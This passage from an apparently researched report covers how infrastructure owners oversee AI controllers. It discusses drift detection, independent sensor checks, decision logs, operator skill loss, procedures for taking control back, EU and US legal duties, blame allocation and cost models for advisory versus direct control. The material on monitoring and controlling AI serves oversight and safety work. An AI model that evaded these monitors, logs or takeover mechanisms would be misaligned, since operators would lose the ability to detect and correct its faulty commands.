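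An owner with 100 such charts would get a false alarm about every five hours, and operators would soon stop investigating them. Raising *h* from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, or one every four days across all the charts, but it increases the average time to detect the half-deviation shift from 38 hours to about 84. The longer delay is probably worth accepting for a chlorine bias that builds up over weeks.

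### Checks that don't depend on the AI's data

Staff can't tell from a low-dose alarm alone whether the analyser is faulty or the river is cleaner and needs less chlorine. They need evidence that doesn't come from the analyser. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sources, including vibration and voltage readings and their own senses. Each kind of check can miss different problems.

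| Check | Silent errors it would reveal | Silent errors it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-held kit or laboratory sample | A biased, frozen or drifting sensor | Faults that come and go between samples, or a bias smaller than the kit's error |
| Duplicate sensor with its own wiring and power | One sensor freezing or drifting, often within minutes | Anything that affects both, such as the same film or a wrong calibration |
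| Mass or energy balance | A faulty flow meter or thermometer, or a leak | Errors that cancel out, or a wrong setpoint that the equipment follows correctly |
| Comparison sites on the old controller | A bias in the AI that many sites share, or extra wear | Faults that affect both controllers |
| Periodic return to the old controller | A gradual loss of performance at one site, or a fallback that no longer works | A faulty sensor that both controllers use, or damage that outlasts the switch |

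Balance checks compare quantities that must physically match. In a server room that draws 600 kilowatts, nearly all the electricity becomes heat, and about 29 litres of water a second, warmed by 5 °C, carry that much away. If the thermometer on the outgoing water reads 1 °C too low, the calculated heat is only about 480 kilowatts, and the gap reveals a fault. A similar check would not catch the biased chlorine analyser. The pump really did deliver the smaller dose it recorded, so the amount of chlorine missing from the storage tank would match the record.

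Comparison sites are most useful when shared weather hides a shared bias. In a fleet of 400 batteries, hot weather may push every site's error in the same direction, but it affects sites with and without the AI. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes most of that effect. If 20 randomly chosen sites stay on the old controller and each site's own error is about 0.5 megawatts, the difference between the averages has a typical error of

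0.5 × √(1/20 + 1/380) ≈ 0.11 megawatts

A bias of 0.1 megawatts per site would not be noticeable in a single comparison, but averaging 25 independent comparisons cuts the typical error to about 0.023 megawatts. The drawback is that 5% of the sites go without the AI's benefits. The owner should pick these sites at random, because a group of the oldest or most difficult sites would make the AI look better than it is.

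An organization with only one plant can switch back to the old controller on some days instead, as in the building-cooling trials. This also gives the operators practice and shows whether the old controller still works after two years of changes to the plant.

### Recording enough to reconstruct a decision

When a check finds an error, engineers have to work out which past commands it affected. One expert's opinion, given to Wilden in October 2026, was that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI's decisions, but no survey shows how common the problem is. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points out that an AI's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on a model whose output can vary by chance, so keeping only the model is not enough to reconstruct a decision.

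| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
| --- | --- |
| Every input as the AI received it, with its time and any gaps the software filled | Whether the AI used frozen, late or invented values |
| Version of the model, its settings and the operating limits in force | Which software made the decision, and whether someone had just changed it |
| The output before and after each safety check | Whether the AI chose the command or a limit altered it |
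| What the operator saw, opened, accepted or rejected, and when | Whether a person reviewed the command |
| The command that reached the equipment, and the measured response | Whether the equipment did what the AI commanded |

CISA and ASD's ACSC also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, distinct from any person or machine. If it sends commands through an operator's account, nobody can later tell its commands from the operator's. All clocks should also be synchronised, because poor synchronisation left the order of events in the Spanish blackout uncertain.

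The log for a narrow controller should include its inputs, since they take up little storage. An AI that reads 50 measurements every five minutes takes in 14,400 numbers a day, which comes to roughly 42 megabytes a year. The log for a language-model agent needs to hold much more, including its instructions, the documents it opened, and every request it sent to other software with the reply. It must also contain the agent's actual output, because running the agent again may produce a different one.

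The owner can test the log before it is needed to investigate an accident. Each month, an engineer who was not on shift picks a past command at random and tries to explain it from the records alone. If the model is deterministic, the engineer can also run the stored version on the stored inputs and check whether it produces the same command. Outsiders may ask for similar evidence. New York has already audited utilities' use of AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

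### How operators lose the ability to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argues that designers automate what they can and leave operators to handle the rest, including emergencies, without the daily practice that would prepare them.

Experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators overshoot and make it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of when and how strongly to act, so an expert who has only watched an automated process for years may control it like a beginner. The swings also make diagnosis harder, because the operator can't tell whether the fault or the last correction caused them.

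Operators also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand would often arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly from an automatic controller has no such preparation. Practice restores operators' skill, but they must still rebuild this picture at every takeover.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier studies, and the accident evidence since then is suggestive but not conclusive. In 2009, faulty airspeed readings on Air France flight 447 led the automatic system to hand control to the crew, who stalled the aircraft over the Atlantic. The accident report, quoted in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, named the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause. That suggests the crew may never have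 had the skill, rather than lost it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding by Casner and Schooler that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tasks of situational awareness after prolonged use of autopilots. The figure is worrying, but it doesn't show how many of those pilots would have failed before.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled experiment, in which 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, software highlighted aircraft that might come too close, and the students had to resolve the conflicts. For the others, the software resolved the conflicts itself. In both groups, the software missed six of 30 conflicts. Students whose software normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the missed ones, though they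 resolved about as many.

The automated part of the session lasted only 90 minutes, so the delay probably reflects lost awareness more than lost skill. A 12-second delay matters little at a water plant but a great deal on a grid that is about to collapse. Students also resolved fewer missed conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual, as many operators do during a storm at the end of a night shift.

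### Recent studies of skill after AI assistance

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* gives the clearest definition of what studies of skill loss should measure. This 2026 paper compares the decisions people make unassisted after a period of using AI with the unassisted decisions they would have made if they had never used it. If their actual decisions are worse, the AI has reduced their skill. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because people and the cases they handle also change for other reasons.

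Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use an AI that marks possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in examinations done without the AI, the share in which these doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises critics' objections that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that related measures did not fall significantly.

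*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with such an AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. A fall to about 23% is within the uncertainty range, so the study doesn't rule out a loss like the Polish one.

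Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the AI with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once people work unaided again. That would be only partly reassuring for a control room, where an operator goes straight from working with the AI to working without it.

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about cause but are further from control-room work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, gave some of them an AI assistant that knew the answers, and then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57%, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. The way the researchers excluded participants may explain part of that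 gap, because they dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI, mostly a weaker group, but only 6 of the 191 with it. In a second experiment that fixed this problem, the figures were 71% with prior AI use and 77% without.

People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers showed the largest drop, solving 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later skill depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. Both experiments used short tasks and novices with little at stake. Neither shows how a trained operator's skills change over five years, and no study yet seems to have measured that in a control room.

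### Why advisory mode doesn't preserve skill by itself

Operators in advisory mode still carry out every action, but entering a setpoint the AI recommends gives them no practice in diagnosing the problem or choosing the response. This limits the benefit of maintained training that CISA and ASD's ACSC attribute to keeping a person in the loop. Bainbridge wrote that an operator following advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'" and reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions alone. Mitchell and colleagues extend the concern to AI agents, arguing that supervising them weakens the abilities needed to supervise them.

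The experiments with hints suggest a compromise: hiding the AI's recommendation in a random tenth of routine cases. This would keep operators practising diagnosis, as well as helping to measure how well they review the AI's advice. Advisory mode keeps operators more aware of the process than direct control does, provided they read the advice. An owner who chooses advisory mode to preserve skill should still have operators work without the AI regularly, and compare their results with those of operators at sites that never had the AI.

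### Taking control back

The triggers for taking control from the AI should be specific enough that nobody has to debate them at three in the morning.

| Trigger | Immediate response |
| --- | --- |
| No new command arrives, or a measured value breaks a limit | The fallback controller takes over automatically |
| Two independent sensors disagree by more than a set amount | A fallback that uses neither sensor takes over |
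| A CUSUM chart sounds an alarm | The AI continues within tighter limits while staff take a sample. It loses control if they can't explain the alarm by the end of the shift |
| An operator distrusts the AI | The operator switches it off without asking permission |

At the water plant, the fallback for a disputed analyser could be a fixed dose per litre of water. The rest of the handover could then go as follows:

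1. The fallback holds the process steady, and an alarm calls the operator.
2. The screen shows why the AI lost control, which readings are in doubt, what the AI changed in the last few hours, and how long the fallback can safely continue.
3. The screen lists which functions the operator now has and which remain automatic. Without this list, two people, or a person and a computer, may each assume that the other is handling the pump.
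4. The operator checks the most important value with an independent instrument, then confirms taking over. Until then, the fallback keeps control.
5. The operator makes small changes and waits for each to take effect.
6. The AI regains control only after someone has found the cause and a named person has approved its return.

The fallback has to last as long as the slowest realistic handover. If the on-call operator needs 5 minutes to answer the alarm, 40 to drive to the plant, 30 to understand the situation and 15 to test the water, the fallback has to last 90 minutes. Some failures cause harm too quickly for any handover. Bainbridge argues that nobody should build a process that can fail this way if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When a failure leaves a few minutes to act, thoroughly practised responses can give the operator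 time to understand what is wrong.

None of these studies establishes a safe practice interval for control rooms, so how often to practise is mostly a matter of judgement. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. For a slow process, a reasonable start would be an hour of manual control a week for each operator, with an unexpected takeover in the simulator every three months. If five operators share the post, the plant would be under manual control for 3% of its running time, which would reduce a 10% energy saving from the AI by about 0.3 percentage points. Owners should schedule practice more often if operators get slower or make more mistakes from one drill to the next.

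Some drills should come late in a night shift, with other alarms sounding, and some should remove the displays that the AI normally provides. Trainers should stage surprise failures in a simulator, since Bainbridge warns that deliberately making a live system fail more often would teach operators to distrust it. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so trainers should also teach general methods, such as stabilising the process before looking for the cause. New staff need the most manual practice because they will have only the skills that drills teach them, while today's operators may be relying on skills they learned before the AI arrived.

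## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

Logging an AI's decisions and training people to override it are good practice everywhere, and in some places they are, or soon will be, legal duties. As of December 2026, the main rules in the EU and the US don't forbid AI from controlling infrastructure, and few of them depend on whether the AI advises operators or controls equipment directly. EU rules depend mainly on the AI's purpose, while US rules deal more with who is on shift and what the owner must report.

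### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Another covers AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances, police or firefighters.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the infrastructure category narrowly. To fall within it, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against risks that could injure people or damage property. AI that only improves efficiency or cost is excluded. The organisation using the AI must also be one that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a separate directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk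 at a city's waterworks but not at a small town's. The critical-entity condition does not apply to AI used for emergency dispatch.

The draft also says to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An AI that works above independent interlocks is therefore more likely to fall outside the category than one that replaces them, which also makes engineering sense.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law moved the starting date for both categories from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains.

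Systems in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs an AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, but that is a poor reason to rush a trial.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

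Neither article requires a person to approve each command, so direct control can comply. The choice between advisory and direct control still matters, because oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. If an AI acts within half a second, a stop button can prevent only the commands that follow the first wrong one, so the owner would have to rely on operating limits to prevent the first.

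### Whether "advisory" takes a system out of the category

A system labeled advisory can still be classified as high-risk. According to the European Commission's draft, human involvement alone doesn't affect the classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that a disclaimer doesn't help either if the marketing suggests a high-risk use.

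Article 6(3) exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions. To qualify, the AI must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Under the draft, an AI that produces a specific recommendation is doing more than preparing, because it plays a decisive role. An AI that sorts outage reports by substation might qualify, but one that recommends opening a particular breaker would not. Splitting a system into modules that each look harmless doesn't secure the exemption, because the draft treats them as one system if their joint output influences the decision.

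McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption will be of little use in infrastructure, because an AI that directly protects equipment does more than a supporting task. For most advisory tools, it is harder to determine whether they are safety components than whether the exemption applies. The table combines examples from the draft and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page.

| AI system | What happens to its output | High-risk? |
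| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic-light controller | It changes the lights | Yes |
| Emergency-call assistant | It helps the call-taker recognise life-threatening cases | Yes |
| Grid anomaly detector for stability, load distribution or shutdown | It supports the operator's decisions | Yes |
| Outage predictor | It warns the control centre, which can switch loads | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | Planners and market participants use it | No |
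| Emergency-call transcriber | The call-taker reads it | No |

The call assistant closely resembles the cardiac-arrest model in the Copenhagen trial, where dispatchers were free to ignore the model's alerts. The assistant is clearly advisory, but it is still high-risk.

The electricity examples are less consistent. The European Commission's page also lists an AI that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, and treats it as not high-risk because it only informs the operator's decision. This system is hard to distinguish from the anomaly detector in the table. The page gives a similar reason for the outage predictor, which "does not act on itself", and adds that a false warning causes no outage. This reasoning comes close to exempting systems just because they advise, which the draft rules out elsewhere. It also overlooks missed warnings. Operators who trust the predictor may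 do nothing when it gives no warning, as the students in the flight simulator often did.

The forecast is the oddest case, because an AI with real control may escape duties that apply to a call assistant with no control. According to the page, a faulty forecast could affect grid stability but has no direct link to harm. Yet a forecast that feeds automatic dispatch can change power plants' output without anyone's approval. Addleshaw Goddard report that the Commission is monitoring proposals to widen the category to systems integral to reliability and continuity, so such forecasts could be covered later.

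The guidelines are a draft and not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An owner whose system is a borderline case would be wise to treat it as high-risk. Much of the extra work, such as keeping logs and training supervisors, is worth doing anyway.

### Binding rules in the United States

Walton reported that New York's Public Service Commission ordered gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026 to report how they use AI. They must file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies, which the regulator will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the reports are due twice a year, starting within 60 days, and must state whether each system uses generative AI or classical machine learning.

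According to Utility Dive, the order defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so it covers advisory tools as well as controllers. The order doesn't limit what an AI may do, but it lets regulators find out how much AI the state's utilities use, which they had said was unclear. An inventory would be more useful to them if it also recorded what happens when the operator does nothing.

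Montana has a law that specifically addresses AI control of infrastructure, but it requires little. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control an infrastructure facility, in whole or in part, must develop a reasonable risk management policy. This duty begins after deployment and has no deadline, and a plan written under federal requirements satisfies it.

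The Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) was originally stricter. It required the owner to have a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, and to test and review them every year. It also required the ability to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The original duties were closer to what a safe handover needs, because a written policy is a weak substitute for a tested one.

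It is also unclear whether Montana's law covers advice. An AI system is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, so a system whose recommendations operators always follow could qualify. But the law doesn't define a consequential decision, and it applies only where the AI "controls" the facility. It also excludes tools that give information or recommendations in natural language, if they have an acceptable use policy against unlawful content. A language model that advises operators would probably be exempt, while a narrow model that gives the same advice as a number might not be.

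NERC's reliability standards for the high-voltage grid are binding, and a violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. One standard, PER-003, requires grid companies to fill their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified staff. Another, TOP-001, makes transmission operators responsible for keeping their area reliable, by acting themselves or instructing others. It also requires them to give control-room staff the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment.

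These standards were not written with AI in mind. An AI can't hold the certificate, so it can't replace the certified person on shift. But that person doesn't have to confirm every command, and relays and automatic generation control have acted without confirmation for decades. The condition in NERC's white paper that operators have the final say therefore goes further than the binding standards.

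The legal status of instructions that an AI alone sends to other companies is uncertain, because NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. A grid company should settle this with its regulator before letting an AI send instructions to power plants the company doesn't own. NERC's standards deal mostly with equipment at 100 kilovolts and above, so regulating an AI that adjusts voltage on neighbourhood lines is largely up to the states.

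### Guidance, contracts and political statements

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, set out a scale of AI autonomy, starting at Level 0 (no AI), in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023).

| Level | Who decides | Nearest mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, insight | A person, with AI help that doesn't affect plant safety or control | Advisory |
| 2, collaboration | A person, who checks and carries out AI recommendations that could affect safety | Advisory or approval |
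| 3, operation | The AI, under human supervision | Veto or direct control |
| 4, fully autonomous | The AI, without human supervision | Direct control |

The scale is a planning tool and is not legally binding. It is useful because it separates levels 1 and 2 by what the advice could affect, which the word "advisory" does not do. NRC regulations have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. The NRC has been rewriting its regulations under an executive order of May 2025, so a plant owner should check the current wording.

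The joint guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary, but a regulator or court could well use it to judge whether an owner took reasonable care.

Owners who build on a commercial language model also accept its developer's terms, which differ widely. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, without human review. Approval mode fits those terms if the review is real, but direct control of a high-stakes function does not. Meta's policy for its Llama 4 models prohibits uses that risk death or injury, including operating critical infrastructure. Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids using its models to disrupt power grids or water treatment, but its list of uses that need human review covers fields such as law and health care, not infrastructure.

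Developers can change these terms at short notice. An owner should check the current version before signing, and make sure the function can still run if a later version forbids using the AI for it. The terms don't affect narrow controllers from other suppliers, which do most of the actual control.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The call creates no duty for utilities. If it leads to rules, their effect will depend on what "control" means. A requirement that people can switch an AI off would allow all four modes, but a requirement that they approve each action would rule out veto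 mode, direct control and perhaps some ordinary automation.

### Who answers for a wrong command

None of these rules assigns blame according to whether the AI advises or controls directly. Regulators usually pursue the company. NERC, for example, penalises the grid company rather than the person on shift. The AI Act divides duties between the developer, who must make oversight possible, and the organisation that uses the system, which must provide capable people to carry it out.

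The EU's new product liability directive increases suppliers' exposure to liability. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or property damage from a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They still have to show that the product was defective, which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct what the AI did.

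An operator can still face dismissal or prosecution for a failure in a system they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The person nearest the failure may absorb the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Approval mode is especially open to this objection because it records the operator's name beside every command.

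Suppose that during a storm an AI requests approval for 30 commands that must all take effect within 20 minutes, and properly checking each one takes two minutes. An operator who approves all 30 can have checked at most ten. The record shows 30 human decisions, but the AI made at least 20 of them. If the operator had refused those 20, correct commands would have gone unsent, and the operator might have been blamed for that instead.

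The usual example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case only partly supports the objection, because investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers.

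On the night of the Überlingen collision, one controller was working two positions while a colleague rested, and maintenance had put the main telephone lines out of service. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, of negligent homicide. The court held people who had arranged the work responsible, rather than looking only at the controller on the radio.

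The best reply to Elish's objection is that authority, time and information must go together. An operator should answer for a command only if they were free to refuse it, had long enough to check it, and could see evidence that would have exposed the error. If any of these was missing, the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the arrangement. In each mode, a fair division might look like this:

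| Mode | The operator answers for | The owner answers for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | Carrying out advice that available evidence contradicted | Workload, training and independent instruments |
| Approval | Confirming a command after a real chance to check it | The number of requests and the time for each |
| Veto | Failing to stop a command that was on screen and readable in time | The length of the delay, and commands sent while nobody could look |
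| Direct control | Ignoring an alarm or failing to take over when able to | The AI's limits, trials and fallback, and the decision to use it |

In every mode, from advisory to direct control, the supplier is responsible for defects and for untrue claims about the AI. An owner can't pass its own share of responsibility to the supplier by buying a product labelled safe, because the supplier doesn't control operating conditions, such as how many requests one operator gets during a storm.

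This division could make operators careless if they expect to escape blame. Some evidence supports this worry. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors than students who were not. But accountability can improve a check only if operators have time to make it, so the finding supports holding them responsible for the ten requests they could examine and not for the other 20.

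Before an accident happens, owners can use simulator tests to measure how long it takes to properly check each kind of command. If operators on shift regularly approve commands faster than that, or requests arrive faster than they can check them, the owner should record the function as direct control and give it the limits and fallback that direct control needs. A named manager should sign for that choice and have the power to add staff, reduce the number of requests or switch the AI off.

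## Choosing between advice and control in three worked cases

A manager who must approve either advice or direct control for a function can compare the two with simple arithmetic, using the catch rate, the refusal rate and the losses from delay. The comparison is mainly useful for showing which input determines the result, and therefore what to measure next.

### The cost of each mode

| Symbol | Meaning |
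| --- | --- |
| p | Share of the AI's decisions that are wrong |
| c | Catch rate, the share of wrong decisions that review stops |
| r | Refusal rate, the share of correct decisions that review rejects |
| h | Harm when a wrong decision takes effect |
| D | Cost of review per decision, from the delay and the reviewer's time |
| M | Loss when review rejects a correct decision |

Under direct control, every wrong decision takes effect, so the average cost per decision is *ph*. In approval mode, every decision costs D, some errors still get through, and reviewers reject some good decisions:

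approval = D + p(1 − c)h + (1 − p)rM

direct control = ph

Direct control is therefore cheaper when

pch < D + (1 − p)rM

This adds the cost of delay to the earlier test of whether review pays. The left side is the harm that review prevents, and the right side is what it costs. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, each does 1,000 units of harm, and reviewers catch half of them. Review costs 1 unit per decision, and reviewers refuse 10% of correct decisions at a loss of 5 units each. Approval then costs about 6.5 units per decision and direct control costs 10. The two are equal when

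p = (D + rM) / (ch + rM)

which is about 0.3% here. If D is larger than *ch*, direct control is cheaper at any error rate.

The same formula applies in advisory mode, but D is larger because the operator also has to enter the command. In veto mode, D is smaller, but *c* counts only the errors someone reads before time runs out.

Choosing fixed automation over the AI is like having a reviewer who instantly rejects everything the AI proposes, so the loss is (1 − p)M. Here *h* must measure how much worse the AI's decision is than what the fixed automation would have done, and M how much better.

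The approach is old. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected costs to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. They needed to know how often failures happen, the miss and false-alarm rates of both the person and the machine, and the costs and benefits of each outcome.

The catch rate and refusal rate tend to rise and fall together. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes human oversight with signal detection theory, in which a person acts once the evidence passes a threshold. Suppose wrong recommendations look on average two standard deviations more suspicious than correct ones. A reviewer whose threshold is halfway between the two averages catches 84% of errors and refuses 16% of good advice. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises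 the catch rate to 98% and the refusal rate to 50%. An owner who assumes a higher *c* should assume a higher *r* too, unless the reviewer has better evidence.

That evidence should come from a source the AI doesn't use. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines their own view with an AI's. If the person does this perfectly, relying on the AI alone is never the best choice. If the person double-counts information they share with the AI, relying on the AI alone becomes the best choice once it is good enough. When the overlap is severe, that happens as soon as the AI is better than the person. An operator who checks a chlorine recommendation against the same analyser the AI uses is probably close to the severe case. This is a mathematical result about an idealised person, but it suggests giving reviewers a separate instrument before concluding that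 they add nothing.

### What the comparison says about silent errors

For a silent error, *c* is close to zero, so *pch* is too. Direct control looks better here only because it avoids the burden of a review that would prevent almost nothing. The harm *ph* is about the same in both modes, and neither protects anyone from it.

The harm *h* also depends on how long the error lasts. If a fault does the same harm *a* every day until someone finds it after *T* days, *h* is *aT*. If the fault grows steadily, like the film on the chlorine analyser, *h* grows roughly with *T*², and finding it in half the time prevents three-quarters of the harm. An independent check that shortens *T* is therefore worth more than any choice of mode.

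Owners should calculate the harm that review prevents separately for visible and silent errors, because averaging across the two can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose 10 decisions in 1,000 contain a visible error that does 100 units of harm, and reviewers catch half of these. Another decision contains a silent error that does 10,000 units, and reviewers catch 2% of those. Review then prevents 0.7 units of harm per decision. Using the average catch rate (46%) and the average harm (1,000 units) would give 5 units, about seven times too much.

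### When errors differ between the modes

So far *p* and *h* have been the same in both modes, which is rarely quite true. A command that was correct when the AI prepared it may be wrong by the time someone confirms it, so approval can raise *p*. Direct control can raise it too, because the AI's small errors accumulate when nobody else is adjusting the system. Direct control also tends to raise *h* for silent errors, since no operator sees the string of odd changes that might give the fault away. With a subscript *a* for approval and *d* for direct control, direct control is cheaper when

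p_d · h_d < D + p_a(1 − c)h_a + (1 − p_a)rM

Operating limits can distort this comparison if they are applied to only one mode. In the example above, direct control cost 10 units and approval cost 6.5. If the owner adds limits that cut *h* from 1,000 to 400, but only under direct control, its cost falls to 4 and it looks like the better choice. The owner could apply the same limits in approval mode, which would reduce its cost to 3.5 and make it the better choice again.

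### Inputs for the three cases

The table's 50% catch rate is within the 35 to 57% that Skitka's students achieved. Its 10% refusal rate is near the low end of the experimental results, between the Copenhagen dispatchers' 7% and the air traffic controllers' 25 to 43%. All the other inputs are invented.

| | Routine reactor switching | Chlorine setpoint, hourly | Ambulance allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
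| Error rate p | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Harm h | €10,000 | $500 | 480 seconds |
| Cost of review D | €20 | $2 | 20 seconds |
| Loss from refusal M | €200 | $4 | 30 seconds |
| **Cost per decision** | | | |
| Fixed automation | €196 | $3.96 | 29 seconds |
| Approval mode | €140 | $4.90 | 30 seconds |
| Direct control | €200 | $5.00 | 14 seconds |

A different mode wins in each column. Several of the margins are small, so the inputs matter more than the totals.

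### Switching reactors for grid voltage

On an ordinary day, the voltage drifts over hours and an operator has time to check whether to connect a reactor. The non-AI alternative is a switch that acts when the voltage crosses a fixed threshold. With the inputs above, approval mode is clearly cheapest. Direct control becomes cheaper than approval if the AI's error rate falls below 0.8%, or about 1 decision in 125. If reviewers are so rushed that they catch only 10% of errors, approval costs €220 and the threshold switch is slightly cheaper than either AI mode.

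Reviewers may well be that rushed. EPRI notes that on the morning of the Iberian blackout, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two voltage setpoints on direct-current links within ten minutes, an average of one action every 25 seconds. But for day-ahead plans such as those from TenneT's GridOptions, D is close to zero and approval is easy to justify.

A fast voltage rise needs a separate calculation because D then includes the chance that waiting causes a blackout. Suppose waiting for approval leads to a blackout in 10 of every 10,000 fast rises. The AI gives a wrong command in 2% of fast rises, and 1% of those wrong commands cause a blackout, so direct control leads to 2 blackouts per 10,000. Even a reviewer who caught every wrong command would prevent only those 2 blackouts, while waiting for the review would cause 10, so direct control is better than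 approval whatever the catch rate.

This result does not depend on what a blackout costs, because the delay and the wrong command both do their harm through a blackout, so its cost cancels out. The result therefore holds even though estimates of the 2025 blackout's cost to Spain differ by a factor of at least four. CaixaBank Research put the effect on Spanish output at less than €400 million. The government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025), and Insurance Journal (2025) reported an estimate of €1.6 billion from CEOE, the main business lobby.

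The cost does matter when choosing between the AI and a threshold switch. If the switch responds badly in 3% of fast rises, it leads to 3 blackouts per 10,000 fast rises, compared with the AI's 2. At ten fast rises a year, the AI's advantage is worth between €0.4 million and €1.6 million annually, which may or may not cover the cost of building and maintaining it. The owner would also need 100 fast rises without an error, or about a decade of operation, to be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 3%. Engineers can test a threshold switch completely before installing it, so the switch is the better choice until tests in a trustworthy simulator show otherwise.

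Published simulations do not settle the AI's error rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) reports that learned controllers did not yet consistently beat conventional methods on simulated grids of up to 500 connection points. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) reports a learned controller for local networks that never broke the voltage limits in its test, while all four methods it was compared with did. Its largest deviation was 4.9% of the normal voltage, which leaves little margin if the limit is the common 5%. People corrected the controller's unsafe actions during training but not during the test. Human judgement used in this way can lower *p* without adding to D.

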